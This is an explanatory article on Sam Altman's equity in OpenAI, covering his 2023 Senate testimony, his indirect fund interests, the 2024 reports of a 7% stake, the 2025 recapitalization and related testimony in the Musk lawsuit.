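# Sam Altman and the reports that he would receive OpenAI equity

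## What did Altman own when he told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI?

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Founders of technology companies usually own a good part of their companies, but Altman has said for years that he owns no part of OpenAI, and he said so under oath to a US Senate committee in May 2023. In September 2024, news organisations reported that a planned restructuring would give him a stake, possibly 7%. He denied that a large grant was planned, and when the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI said he would get no stake.

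Whether Altman had equity matters more at OpenAI than it would at an ordinary company, because OpenAI began as a charity, the charity controls the business, and Altman sat on the charity's board when he testified. A director who stands to make a fortune from the business has a personal reason to put profit first.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between direct equity and an indirect interest. Direct equity means shares or units in OpenAI that Altman holds in his own name or receives as pay. An indirect interest means exposure to OpenAI's value through a fund that holds a stake in the company. As far as anyone has shown, Altman had no direct equity in May 2023. He did have an indirect interest, which he didn't mention to the senators.

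### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell to investors. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm called OpenAI LP, explaining that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission.

The new arm was a capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could hold stakes but could earn only up to a set multiple of what they had put in. The cap was 100 times for the first round of investors, and any returns above the cap went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or worked there signed papers accepting that OpenAI's charter came ahead of their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

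If directors owned stakes in the partnership, they would be voting on their own payouts. OpenAI therefore allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes at any one time, and barred those directors from voting on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. A director with no financial stake in the board's decisions is called a disinterested director.

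In March 2019 the board had eight members, and three of them worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. A minority of eight is at most three. Had all three employees taken stakes, they would have used up the whole allowance, and none of the five outsiders could have held anything. (One of the five, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation among the investors. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether that counted.)

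Altman would also have lost his vote on payouts if he had held a stake. He took none, so he remained a disinterested director while running the company. This is slightly odd, because the rule covered only money, and a chief executive has plenty of other reasons to favour the business, such as status and power.

### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) is a rush transcription of the hearing, with a warning to check quotations against the video. All three witnesses swore to tell "the truth, the whole truth, nothing but the truth" before testifying.

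John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job.

Kennedy asked Altman, "You make a lot of money. Do you?" Altman began "I make no…", broke off, and said, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy sounded surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman replied, "I'm doing this cuz I love it," and Kennedy's turn ended.

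Kennedy asked about money and never used the word "equity". Altman brought it up himself. His answer about salary was slightly imprecise but fair in spirit. Emma Burleigh in Fortune (2025) put his pay at $76,001 a year, which is more than health insurance costs but very little for the head of a company that size.

Five weeks later, at a Bloomberg technology conference, Altman said he had wondered whether to "take one share of equity so I never have to answer this question". Fortune (2023) reported that his original reason for holding no stake was that a majority of directors had to be independent of the company. He also said he already had enough money. He has since come to regret holding no stake.

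OpenAI's 2019 announcement gives no minimum size for a stake, so on a literal reading, owning a single share would have made Altman a director with a financial interest and taken away his vote on payouts. The public would have learned nothing useful about his motives from a stake that small.

### The Y Combinator fund

Altman had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator that gives young companies money and training in return for a share of them. The interest dates from his time as Y Combinator's president, from 2014 to 2019, which included OpenAI's early days. As a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund, he put money in and took a passive share of whatever the fund earned. The fund held a stake in OpenAI, so his share of the fund would gain value if OpenAI did.

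Gruber (2026) traces the link between the two organisations to 2016, when an offshoot called YC Research gave OpenAI seed money. That money can't be the source of the equity, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares. The fund's stake must come from an investment in the for-profit arm.

Fortune's June 2023 article used the word "immaterial" for Altman's share of the fund's OpenAI stake. No dollar figure is publicly known, nor is the percentage of the fund's money that Altman supplied. His share could be worth far less than Y Combinator's own stake, which Gruber supposed must be worth billions at OpenAI's current valuation. As an invented example, if the fund's OpenAI stake were worth $1 billion and Altman had supplied 1% of the fund's money, his share would be worth about $10 million before fees. If he had supplied 0.1%, it would be worth about $1 million.

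An interest of this kind grows with the company, and OpenAI has grown enormously since the summer of 2023, so an amount that was "immaterial" then may not be now. An amount can also be immaterial to a man as rich as Altman and still be more than a listener would expect from someone who has just said he has no equity.

The best-known complaint came from Marcus, who had testified at the same hearing. In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then taken him back, Marcus wrote that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was "only half the truth". As Gruber quotes him, Marcus accepted that Altman held no direct equity to his knowledge, but objected that Altman had not told the Senate about his indirect interest. Marcus presented this interest as something he had found by poking around, although Fortune had reported it six months earlier and OpenAI's own website also named the Y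 Combinator fund.

### The Sequoia fund

TechCrunch reported on 19 December 2024 that Altman had also once had an indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, and had since sold it. Neither the size of this interest nor the date of the sale is known, so he may or may not have held it when Kennedy asked his question.

The unknown date when Altman's Sequoia position ended probably matters more than the amount of money involved. In June 2023, Fortune described the Y Combinator interest as the only way he stood to gain. If he still held the Sequoia position that month, that fuller public account was also incomplete, and the complaint about his Senate answer is somewhat stronger.

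### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, a third holding that Altman's critics often mention alongside the other two, invests in other companies that build on AI. Owning the fund doesn't give anyone a share of OpenAI.

According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, the OpenAI Startup Fund launched at the end of 2021 with $175 million and Microsoft among its investors, and grew to more than $325 million in gross assets. It invested in companies such as Harvey, Cursor and Ambience Healthcare. OpenAI called the fund its corporate venture arm, but Altman legally owned it. In a venture fund, limited partners supply most of the money, and a general partner picks the investments and normally takes a cut of the profits. According to BTW Media, Altman raised money from outside limited partners and kept complete control over the investments.

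Altman owned and controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund until the spring of 2024. *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that a filing of 29 March with the US Securities and Exchange Commission recorded the change. Control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped to manage the fund since 2021. OpenAI said it had put the fund under Altman's legal control because that was the quickest way to get it started. It said the arrangement was temporary and involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

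Someone can own a fund's general partner and have no financial interest in it if he has signed away the profits, so OpenAI's account is coherent. Confirming it would require the fund's partnership agreement.

Helen Toner, who left the nonprofit's board after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company but had not told the board he owned the fund. Rude Vulture, a minor website and a weak source, summarises deposition testimony from a later lawsuit that directors were also surprised to learn of his ownership. OpenAI's statement addresses the suspicion that Altman was making money from the fund, but not Toner's complaint about what he told the board. Her complaint is serious, but it has little bearing on whether he had equity in OpenAI.

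### The cross-examination of May 2026

On 12 May 2026, almost three years after the hearing, Altman had to defend his answer in court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company, alleging that they had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed in his testimony his indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

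He also told the jury that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and had then given its early employees "a multiple of that" in his own equity interests. OpenAI had no shares at the time, so these were presumably interests in other companies. If so, he was using his own wealth to help staff OpenAI, which fits his claim that he wasn't in it for the money.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, spent much of the cross-examination on whether Altman tells the truth. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), one of his examples was the Senate testimony, in which Altman said he had no equity and left out his indirect interest. AIChief's *Sam Altman* gives the fullest account of Altman's reply, but it rewrites a TechCrunch court report, so the quotes may not be exact. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," Altman conceded. He added that people understand "what it means to be a passive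 owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether he had taken Kennedy for "a very sophisticated investor".

Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. But the Y Combinator interest was substantiated, because Altman had just confirmed it. Tech Brew's statement that Altman "now" appears to have had a stake in 2023 makes this sound like a new discovery, though Fortune had described the stake at the time. The jury had rejected the lawsuit by 19 May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman's Senate answer was candid.

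### Was the answer true?

Altman's statement was true if taken as a literal claim about direct equity. Musk's lawyers had access to internal documents, a strong motive to find a hidden shareholding, and the chance to question Altman under oath. They confronted him with a passive position in somebody else's fund, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that he held nothing else. His statement also fits ordinary usage, since a person whose pension is in an index fund can say "I don't own any Apple shares" without anyone calling it a lie.

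But Kennedy wanted to know whether the man asking Congress to license his industry was getting rich from it, not what legal form his holdings took. Altman answered that he received a token salary, had no equity, and did the work because he loved it. Kennedy's joke about needing an agent makes sense only if he took this to mean that Altman had no way to profit from OpenAI's success. Altman heard the joke, so he could tell how Kennedy had understood his answer, and he didn't correct him.

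Altman's defence in court doesn't help him much on this point. Investors do understand that a person can own pieces of many companies through funds. But knowing this wouldn't help anyone guess that Altman had such an arrangement, or that this particular fund held OpenAI. At most, a sophisticated listener could have noticed that "no equity" left room for a fund and asked a follow-up question. Kennedy had opened his remarks by supposing that many members of Congress don't understand AI, and had asked for plain English.

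In Altman's defense, he was answering off the cuff at the end of a senator's time, in a light-hearted exchange on a point that nobody had told him to prepare. If his stake in the fund really was trivial, Kennedy got a roughly accurate idea of how much Altman stood to make. But only Altman knew the size of the stake, and he decided for the senator that it wasn't worth mentioning. He had also raised the subject of equity himself, and he could have quickly added "apart from a small amount through an old fund."

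OpenAI's rule for its directors had the same gap. It restricted stakes "in the partnership", but a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund holds a stake in the fund rather than in the partnership. On that wording, Altman was still a disinterested director in May 2023 and could vote on payouts to investors. Yet one of those investors would have been a fund that passed part of its gains on to him, the sort of conflict the rule existed to prevent.

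## What was reported in September 2024, and what did Altman and the board deny?

In September 2024 OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion, and the cap on investors' returns made that harder. Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* that Altman had told staff the structure would change the following year. On 25 September, Reuters and Bloomberg separately reported that the change might give him direct equity. Altman and the chair of OpenAI's board responded the next day.

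### Reuters reported equity, and Bloomberg reported 7%

Reuters published first, in a story time-stamped 4:14 p.m. Hu and Cai (2024), in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*, reported that OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Under the plan, the nonprofit would continue to exist and own a minority stake, but its board would no longer control the business.

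Xinhua's *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity* (2024) is Reuters' text under the Chinese news agency's byline. According to that text, Altman would receive equity for the first time, though the amount was unclear, and OpenAI was also trying to remove the cap on investors' returns. The anonymous sources said that lawyers and shareholders were still working out the plan, and the nonprofit's nine directors would have to approve any change.

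OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist". This didn't deny the report, because Reuters' sources had also said that the nonprofit would continue to exist. The spokesperson didn't address their more controversial claim that the nonprofit would lose control, or Altman's equity.

Later the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman, also citing anonymous people familiar with the matter. It warned that the stake was still under negotiation and "could change or not materialize". The text of Bloomberg's story seems to be the one in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit entity, 7% stake for Sam Altman* (2024). Semafor's *OpenAI to restructure as for-profit, giving Sam Altman equity stake* (2024), a summary of the Reuters story posted at 6:05 pm Eastern time, mentions equity but no percentage.

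Bloomberg reported the 7% figure from its own sources, but many later accounts wrongly credit it to Reuters. Reuters reported that Altman would get equity and said the amount was unclear. Bloomberg acknowledged that Reuters had reported the equity first. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI to become for-profit firm with stake for CEO Sam Altman*, credited each claim to the right outlet the next morning. The mistake matters because Altman later ridiculed the 7% figure, and a reader who thinks Reuters reported it could easily take his ridicule as a denial that he would get any equity.

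### Where the $10.5 billion comes from

The headline figure is 7% of OpenAI's expected valuation:

0.07 × $150 billion = $10.5 billion

Quartz gave this figure, while Bloomberg wrote more cautiously that the deal could add more than $10 billion to Altman's net worth.

The $150 billion was the valuation OpenAI hoped to get in a funding round that hadn't closed. Hemmadi pointed out that this valuation depended on whether OpenAI could make investing in it more lucrative, given the cap on investors' returns. So the value of Altman's possible stake depended partly on the same restructuring that would give it to him.

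The reports also don't make clear whether the $150 billion included the $6.5 billion of new money. If it did, and Altman received 7% before the new investors diluted his stake, the stake would have been worth about $10 billion (7% of $143.5 billion). If it didn't, and he held 7% after they invested, it would have been about $11 billion (7% of $156.5 billion). Either way, the headline figure is about right as a value on paper, but companies usually make executives wait years for granted shares, and neither report included any terms.

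### The staff meeting of 26 September

On Wednesday of the same week, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced that she was leaving, and two senior research leaders did the same within hours. Altman told staff that he would answer their questions at a company-wide meeting the next day.

On the Thursday, before the meeting, Altman said in an interview at a conference in Turin that the departures had nothing to do with the restructuring, and that the board had been thinking about restructuring "for almost a year independently". So he publicly confirmed that the board was considering a change of structure, which was the background to both reports.

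The meeting took place by video late that day. CNBC's account, published in NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive...*, relies on one attendee who asked not to be named. According to this person, Altman said it was "just not true" that there were plans to give him a "giant equity stake". He said of possibly getting equity, "There are no current plans here." Altman and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, both told staff that investors had raised concerns that he had no equity.

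Quartz credits the best-known word from that day, "ludicrous", to The Information, a technology news site, and adds that Altman called 7% too high. CNBC's account doesn't include the word. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, quoted The Information's passage in his newsletter. It reports that Altman told "some employees" on the Thursday that there were "good reasons" he shouldn't take equity, but he didn't elaborate. He also said investors were pushing for a grant. The passage probably comes from "Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn", an article by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati that the site's founder recommended to subscribers in Lessin (2024), *Editor's Pick*.

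"Some employees" could refer to people at the company-wide meeting or in a smaller conversation. The Information also relied on an unnamed person who had heard the remarks, possibly the same person who spoke to CNBC, so the two accounts can't be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

The reason Altman had given for refusing equity was that OpenAI needed a majority of disinterested directors. That reason would have been much weaker under the reported plan, because the nonprofit's board would no longer have controlled the business. He may have had other reasons, but he later changed his mind. He told Vanity Fair in an interview published in October 2026 that not taking stock had been a mistake, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second to its mission*.

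A 7% stake would not have been ludicrous as a percentage. *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) quotes a pay consultant who put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million. But founders normally get their shares at the start, when the shares are worth almost nothing and may stay that way. Altman would have been getting his after most of the growth had happened. Reuters put OpenAI's valuation at $14 billion in 2021, when 7% would have been worth just under $1 billion. Three years later the same percentage was worth more than ten times as much, so it is easy to see why he would find the number embarrassing.

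### What the board's chair said

Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, told CNBC in a written statement that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, but that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made". When Fortune asked OpenAI about a possible stake, a spokesperson referred it to Taylor's statement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*), which makes the statement the closest thing to an official position.

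Taylor didn't say when the discussions took place, who started them, or whether Altman, one of the nine directors, was present.

### Which statements conflict?

| Claim | Who reported or made it | Basis | Response from OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit would lose control and keep a minority stake | Reuters | Anonymous sources | A spokesperson said it would "continue to exist" |
| Altman would receive equity | Reuters | Anonymous sources | Taylor said the board had discussed it and decided nothing |
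| A 7% stake was under discussion | Bloomberg | Anonymous sources | Taylor said there had been no discussion of specific figures, and Altman reportedly called 7% "ludicrous" |
| There were "no current plans" for Altman to get equity | Altman, in CNBC's account | One anonymous attendee | Taylor's statement is compatible with this |
| Investors were concerned that he had none | Altman and Friar, in CNBC's account | One anonymous attendee | Taylor's statement doesn't address this |

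Reuters wrote that Altman "will also receive equity", but Taylor said no decision had been made. Reuters also reported that the plan was unfinished and needed the board's approval. Most likely, a draft of the plan included equity for Altman and the directors hadn't voted on it. If so, Reuters had good information, but its headline was too definite.

It's harder to reconcile Taylor's statement with Bloomberg's report, because whether they conflict depends on whose discussions each meant. Bloomberg attributed the discussions to "OpenAI", which could mean directors, executives or the company's advisers. Taylor began by talking about the board, then said that no figures "have been discussed" without saying by whom. If he meant only the board, then investors or lawyers could have been negotiating over 7% without the directors having considered it, and both statements would be true. If he meant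 everyone at OpenAI, or if Bloomberg's sources meant the directors, then either Taylor or Bloomberg was wrong, but no public information shows which reading is correct.

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Altman's remarks contradicted the reports of a 7% stake, which goes a bit too far. Bloomberg had described a proposal that might come to nothing, and a company can discuss a proposal without planning to carry it out. "Ludicrous" is an opinion about the number, and Altman could have held it while knowing that somebody had suggested 7%. "Just not true" is the nearest he came to denying a fact, but in CNBC's account he was denying a plan for a "giant" stake. He could have said all of this and still accepted, say, 1% a year later without having lied. At the same $150 billion valuation, 1% would have been worth $1.5 billion.

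Fortune's reporting by Goldman and colleagues four days later fits this reading. One person familiar with the situation said that investors were "pushing hard" for Altman to have a stake and that he was pushing back. A former employee guessed that Altman wanted the new structure to settle in before the board and shareholders decided what to offer him. If so, every denial could be true and Altman could still end up with equity. The article also called 7% "the plan currently under consideration", despite reporting Taylor's statement that there were no specific figures. It cited no new source for the number, so it adds little to Bloomberg's report.

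Altman and Taylor don't contradict each other, but Taylor was more forthcoming. In CNBC's account, Altman told his staff that there were no plans and that investors were concerned. CNBC doesn't quote him as telling them that the board had been discussing equity for him, which an employee worried by the morning's headlines would most have wanted to know. CNBC's source may have left that out, but if Altman did, it was the same kind of omission as in his Senate testimony.

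Altman's denial reached the public through anonymous sources, as the leaks did, although people often describe it as on the record. Taylor was the only person who put his name to a statement about Altman's equity. His statement is also the best evidence that the leaks had some basis, since he confirmed that the board was considering whether to pay Altman in equity. The 7% figure has no such confirmation. Altman received no stake when the restructuring closed in 2025, but that doesn't refute the figure, because Bloomberg had said that the grant might never happen.

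### Did the Musk lawsuit reveal any more?

Press coverage of Musk's lawsuit has produced no further evidence about what the board considered in 2024. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions that Altman and former directors gave in 2025. Heath (2026) picked out the highlights in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. They include a text exchange showing that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had about $4 billion of vested shares in November 2023, but nothing about the later talks on equity for Altman.

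Taylor and Altman both testified in May 2026. The day-by-day coverage in Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*, deals with Altman's honesty, his firing in 2023 and Musk's wish to control the company, but not the 2024 discussions about Altman's pay.

In one of the depositions, Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that fired Altman, said she had doubts about whether Taylor could make "disinterested decisions" about him. As Heath quotes her, she was worried about partiality towards Altman, and she recalled that Taylor himself may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. She was describing her view of Taylor as a candidate for the board in 2023, so her doubts don't show that his statement the following year was false. They do bear on how far to trust his account, though, because he was the only named witness to the board's discussions.

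## Did Altman receive equity in the 2025 recapitalization or afterwards?

No. On the day the restructuring closed, OpenAI said Altman was not getting a stake, and a year later he said he still held no direct equity. But neither he nor the company has ruled out a later grant, and the published terms of OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general don't forbid one.

### The December 2024 plan and the May 2025 reversal

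On 27 December 2024, three months after the leaks, OpenAI published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2024). It said investors putting in large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The corporation would run and control the business. The nonprofit would get shares at a valuation set by independent advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

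Reuters' anonymous sources were right that the nonprofit was due to lose control. This makes it somewhat more likely that they were also right about a draft that included equity for Altman. The published plan doesn't mention equity for him.

On 5 May 2025 Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control of OpenAI's business after all, following talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Taken literally, "everyone" would include Altman, but he was explaining what would replace the capped interests, and he wrote nothing about a stake of his own. Taylor declined to tell reporters that day how large even the nonprofit's stake would be, according to Fortune (2025), so OpenAI's silence about a stake for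 Altman is weak evidence either way.

### How capped interests became ordinary shares

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. Before then, the 100-times cap limited someone who had put $10 million into the first round to $1 billion. Afterwards the same investor held ordinary shares and would keep the full $3 billion if they were one day worth that much. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the caps disappeared for employees as well as for outside investors.

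The nonprofit gave up its claim to the returns above the caps and received a fixed percentage of the company instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split at closing:

| Holder | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

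OpenAI published the $130 billion figure, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion ($130 billion ÷ 0.26). The other two values are calculated from that total. OpenAI didn't say how the 47% divides between employees and investors.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases with the price. This restores some of what the nonprofit lost when the caps were removed, since it would again take a larger share if OpenAI became extremely valuable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the value of the nonprofit's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

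A recapitalization exchanges old interests for new ones, and Altman had no direct interest to exchange. He would have received equity only if the board had granted him new shares as part of the deal. At the closing valuation, a 7% grant would have been worth $35 billion, more than a quarter of what the nonprofit received, and it would have reduced the other owners' percentages.

The board would also have had to defend the grant to the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the 7% figure, partly to make sure the nonprofit got a fair financial deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Directors may not have wanted to explain a $35 billion award to her, but this is a guess, because OpenAI has not publicly said why Altman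 was left out.

The recapitalization may still have made him slightly richer. OpenAI says all its equity holders now own the same type of ordinary stock, and those holders should include the Y Combinator fund in which he has a passive share. If the fund's returns were capped before, the recapitalization removed that cap along with everyone else's.

### What did OpenAI's no-stake statement rule out?

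In a one-sentence Reuters story, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake in newly restructured firm*, Sophia reported that Altman "is not getting a stake in the newly restructured company", and attributed this to OpenAI. The story has no named spokesperson, direct quotation or reason for the decision. Taylor's announcement that day, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), doesn't mention equity for Altman.

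The sentence under the Reuters headline describes only who was getting shares in the deal that had just closed. OpenAI could have said it truthfully while expecting to grant Altman shares a year later. The headline's "will not get" could be read as a promise about the future, but OpenAI would probably have stated such a promise clearly, because a commitment never to give him equity would have been good publicity when critics were accusing the company of enriching insiders.

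The statement does settle what happened at the closing. Altman did not get the 7% that Bloomberg had reported, or any smaller grant.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to the recapitalization, because its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has charitable assets in California. Neither the list of commitments published by the Delaware Department of Justice nor the full agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) contains a term on executives' equity.

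California's agreement regulates who would decide whether to give Altman shares. A majority of the public benefit corporation's directors must be independent, so they can't be employees or managers or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The corporation must also have a compensation committee made up only of independent directors, which excludes Altman because he is an employee. A proposal to give him shares would presumably go to that committee.

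OpenAI may not have to notify California before awarding Altman shares. The agreement requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change of control or a new mission, but the list doesn't include executive pay. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but a share award probably doesn't fit that description.

The new independence test is also looser than the 2019 rules, which restricted directors' stakes of any size. Under California's test, the corporation's own board decides whether an interest could compromise a director's judgment, so a director might own some shares and still count as independent. The agreement calls for conflict of interest policies but doesn't specify when a director with shares must abstain.

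These terms greatly weaken the reason Altman gave in 2023 for holding no equity, which was that OpenAI needed a majority of independent directors. At the closing, OpenAI listed eight directors of the nonprofit and called all of them except Altman independent. All eight except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board, so six of its seven directors were independent. Altman's job already kept him from counting as independent on either board, so giving him shares would not reduce the number of independent directors.

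A grant would still matter when the directors vote. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, welcomed this rule but regretted that it doesn't explicitly cover other decisions where money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. If Altman owned shares, the rule would require him to ignore their value when voting on whether to release a dangerous model, but not when voting on whether to lobby against a safety law.

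### Greg Brockman's stake

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded the company with Altman. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the mission had always been his main motivation, with money second. Wang reports that Brockman's stake was by then worth an estimated $30 billion or just under. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left in 2024, put his own stake at about $7 billion.

The following month, the Associated Press put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. At that valuation, Brockman owned about 3.5% of the company and Sutskever about 0.8%. The 7% stake that Altman called too high in 2024 would have been worth almost $60 billion, before any dilution by later investors.

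The 2019 rules would have allowed Altman to hold shares while he was a director, as Sutskever did, provided that enough of the other directors held none.

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's wealth against him. One of them, Marc Toberoff, asked people to imagine the president of St Jude's, a children's charity hospital, doing "something like that". The lawyers had no comparable holding of Altman's to cite.

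Brockman and Altman also have financial ties outside OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May to ask how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest. Citing Reuters' coverage of the trial, the committee's chairman, James Comer, noted that Brockman holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. So Brockman stands to gain if Altman's other investments do well.

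### The 2026 filing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a step towards selling shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while". Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026.

Altman gave the most recent account of his own holdings in the Vanity Fair interview in which he called his lack of stock a mistake. The magazine recorded the interview on 11 September and published it on 5 October. Dina reports that Altman confirmed he had no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through his old Y Combinator investment. This answer was far more complete than the one he had given Senator Kennedy, although he didn't say how large the exposure was.

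Altman's answer is good evidence that OpenAI gave him no shares in the year after the recapitalization, because he was speaking while a share sale was in preparation and a false answer would probably have come out. It doesn't rule out an informal understanding about a future award, since he could expect shares without yet holding them. No grant or formal proposal for one had become public by early December 2026.

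### What a prospectus would show

The public can't read the June filing. The SEC lets a company submit a draft for private review, but the company must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what the prospectus, the main document in the filing, must contain.

OpenAI would have to list Altman by name in a table of share ownership, even if his entry were zero, because he is a director and the chief executive. The table covers shares a person can vote or sell, plus any he has a right to acquire within 60 days, such as through stock options. A separate pay table would give his salary, any bonus and the value of any share awards for the last full year. OpenAI would normally also have to describe an important award made after that year ended, so a large grant timed for the listing would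 be hard to hide.

Altman's Y Combinator interest might not appear anywhere. A passive investor in a fund usually can't vote or sell the shares the fund owns, so the ownership table wouldn't list them as Altman's. A prospectus could therefore comply with the rules while showing Altman with no shares and omitting the Y Combinator interest, which he also left out of his Senate testimony.

His other investments are more likely to appear in a prospectus, which must disclose deals worth more than $120,000 between the company and its directors or executives, including deals in which they have a material interest through another business. The House Oversight Committee, relying on the Wall Street Journal, said Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company where he had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion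 at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. If OpenAI made such an investment shortly before listing, the prospectus would probably have to disclose it and Altman's interest in it.

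## Would a stake make Altman's incentives better or worse?

Altman's critics argued that shares would give him a financial reason to put growth ahead of OpenAI's mission. Investors replied that a chief executive without shares has too little reason to look after the company. Altman now thinks he should have taken the stock, partly because people trusted him less for refusing it. The critics are probably right that shares would push him toward growth, but his investments in other companies create conflicts of interest even without a stake in OpenAI.

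### Would shares reward him for moving too fast?

OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Keeping this promise could cost shareholders much of the value of their shares.

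Former employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates tried to protect this promise, among other safeguards, in an April 2025 open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025). They asked whether any director would get shares in the restructured company, and wanted a majority of the board to have "no direct or indirect personal interests" in the business. The word "indirect" would have covered Altman's Y Combinator interest, which OpenAI's 2019 rule missed. But Altman could still have owned shares under their demand, as long as most directors had no interest in the business.

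Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, discussed his equity more directly in December 2024, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. In *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, it argued that Altman would be on both sides of the negotiation over what the business owed the charity. Shares would have made this worse, because any money the charity didn't get would have stayed in a company he partly owned. The group also warned of "improper inurement", the legal term for a charity's assets ending up with its insiders. This is mostly an objection to how Altman would have got the shares, and it became much weaker when the deal closed without a stake for him.

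Musk alleged in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that Altman already owned equity, personally or through another entity, and that his denials were "grossly and intentionally misleading". The allegation was made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but doesn't know first-hand. The only interest that emerged at trial was the Y Combinator one. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman to give the charity "all equity and other personal financial benefits" from the for-profit business, according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'*.

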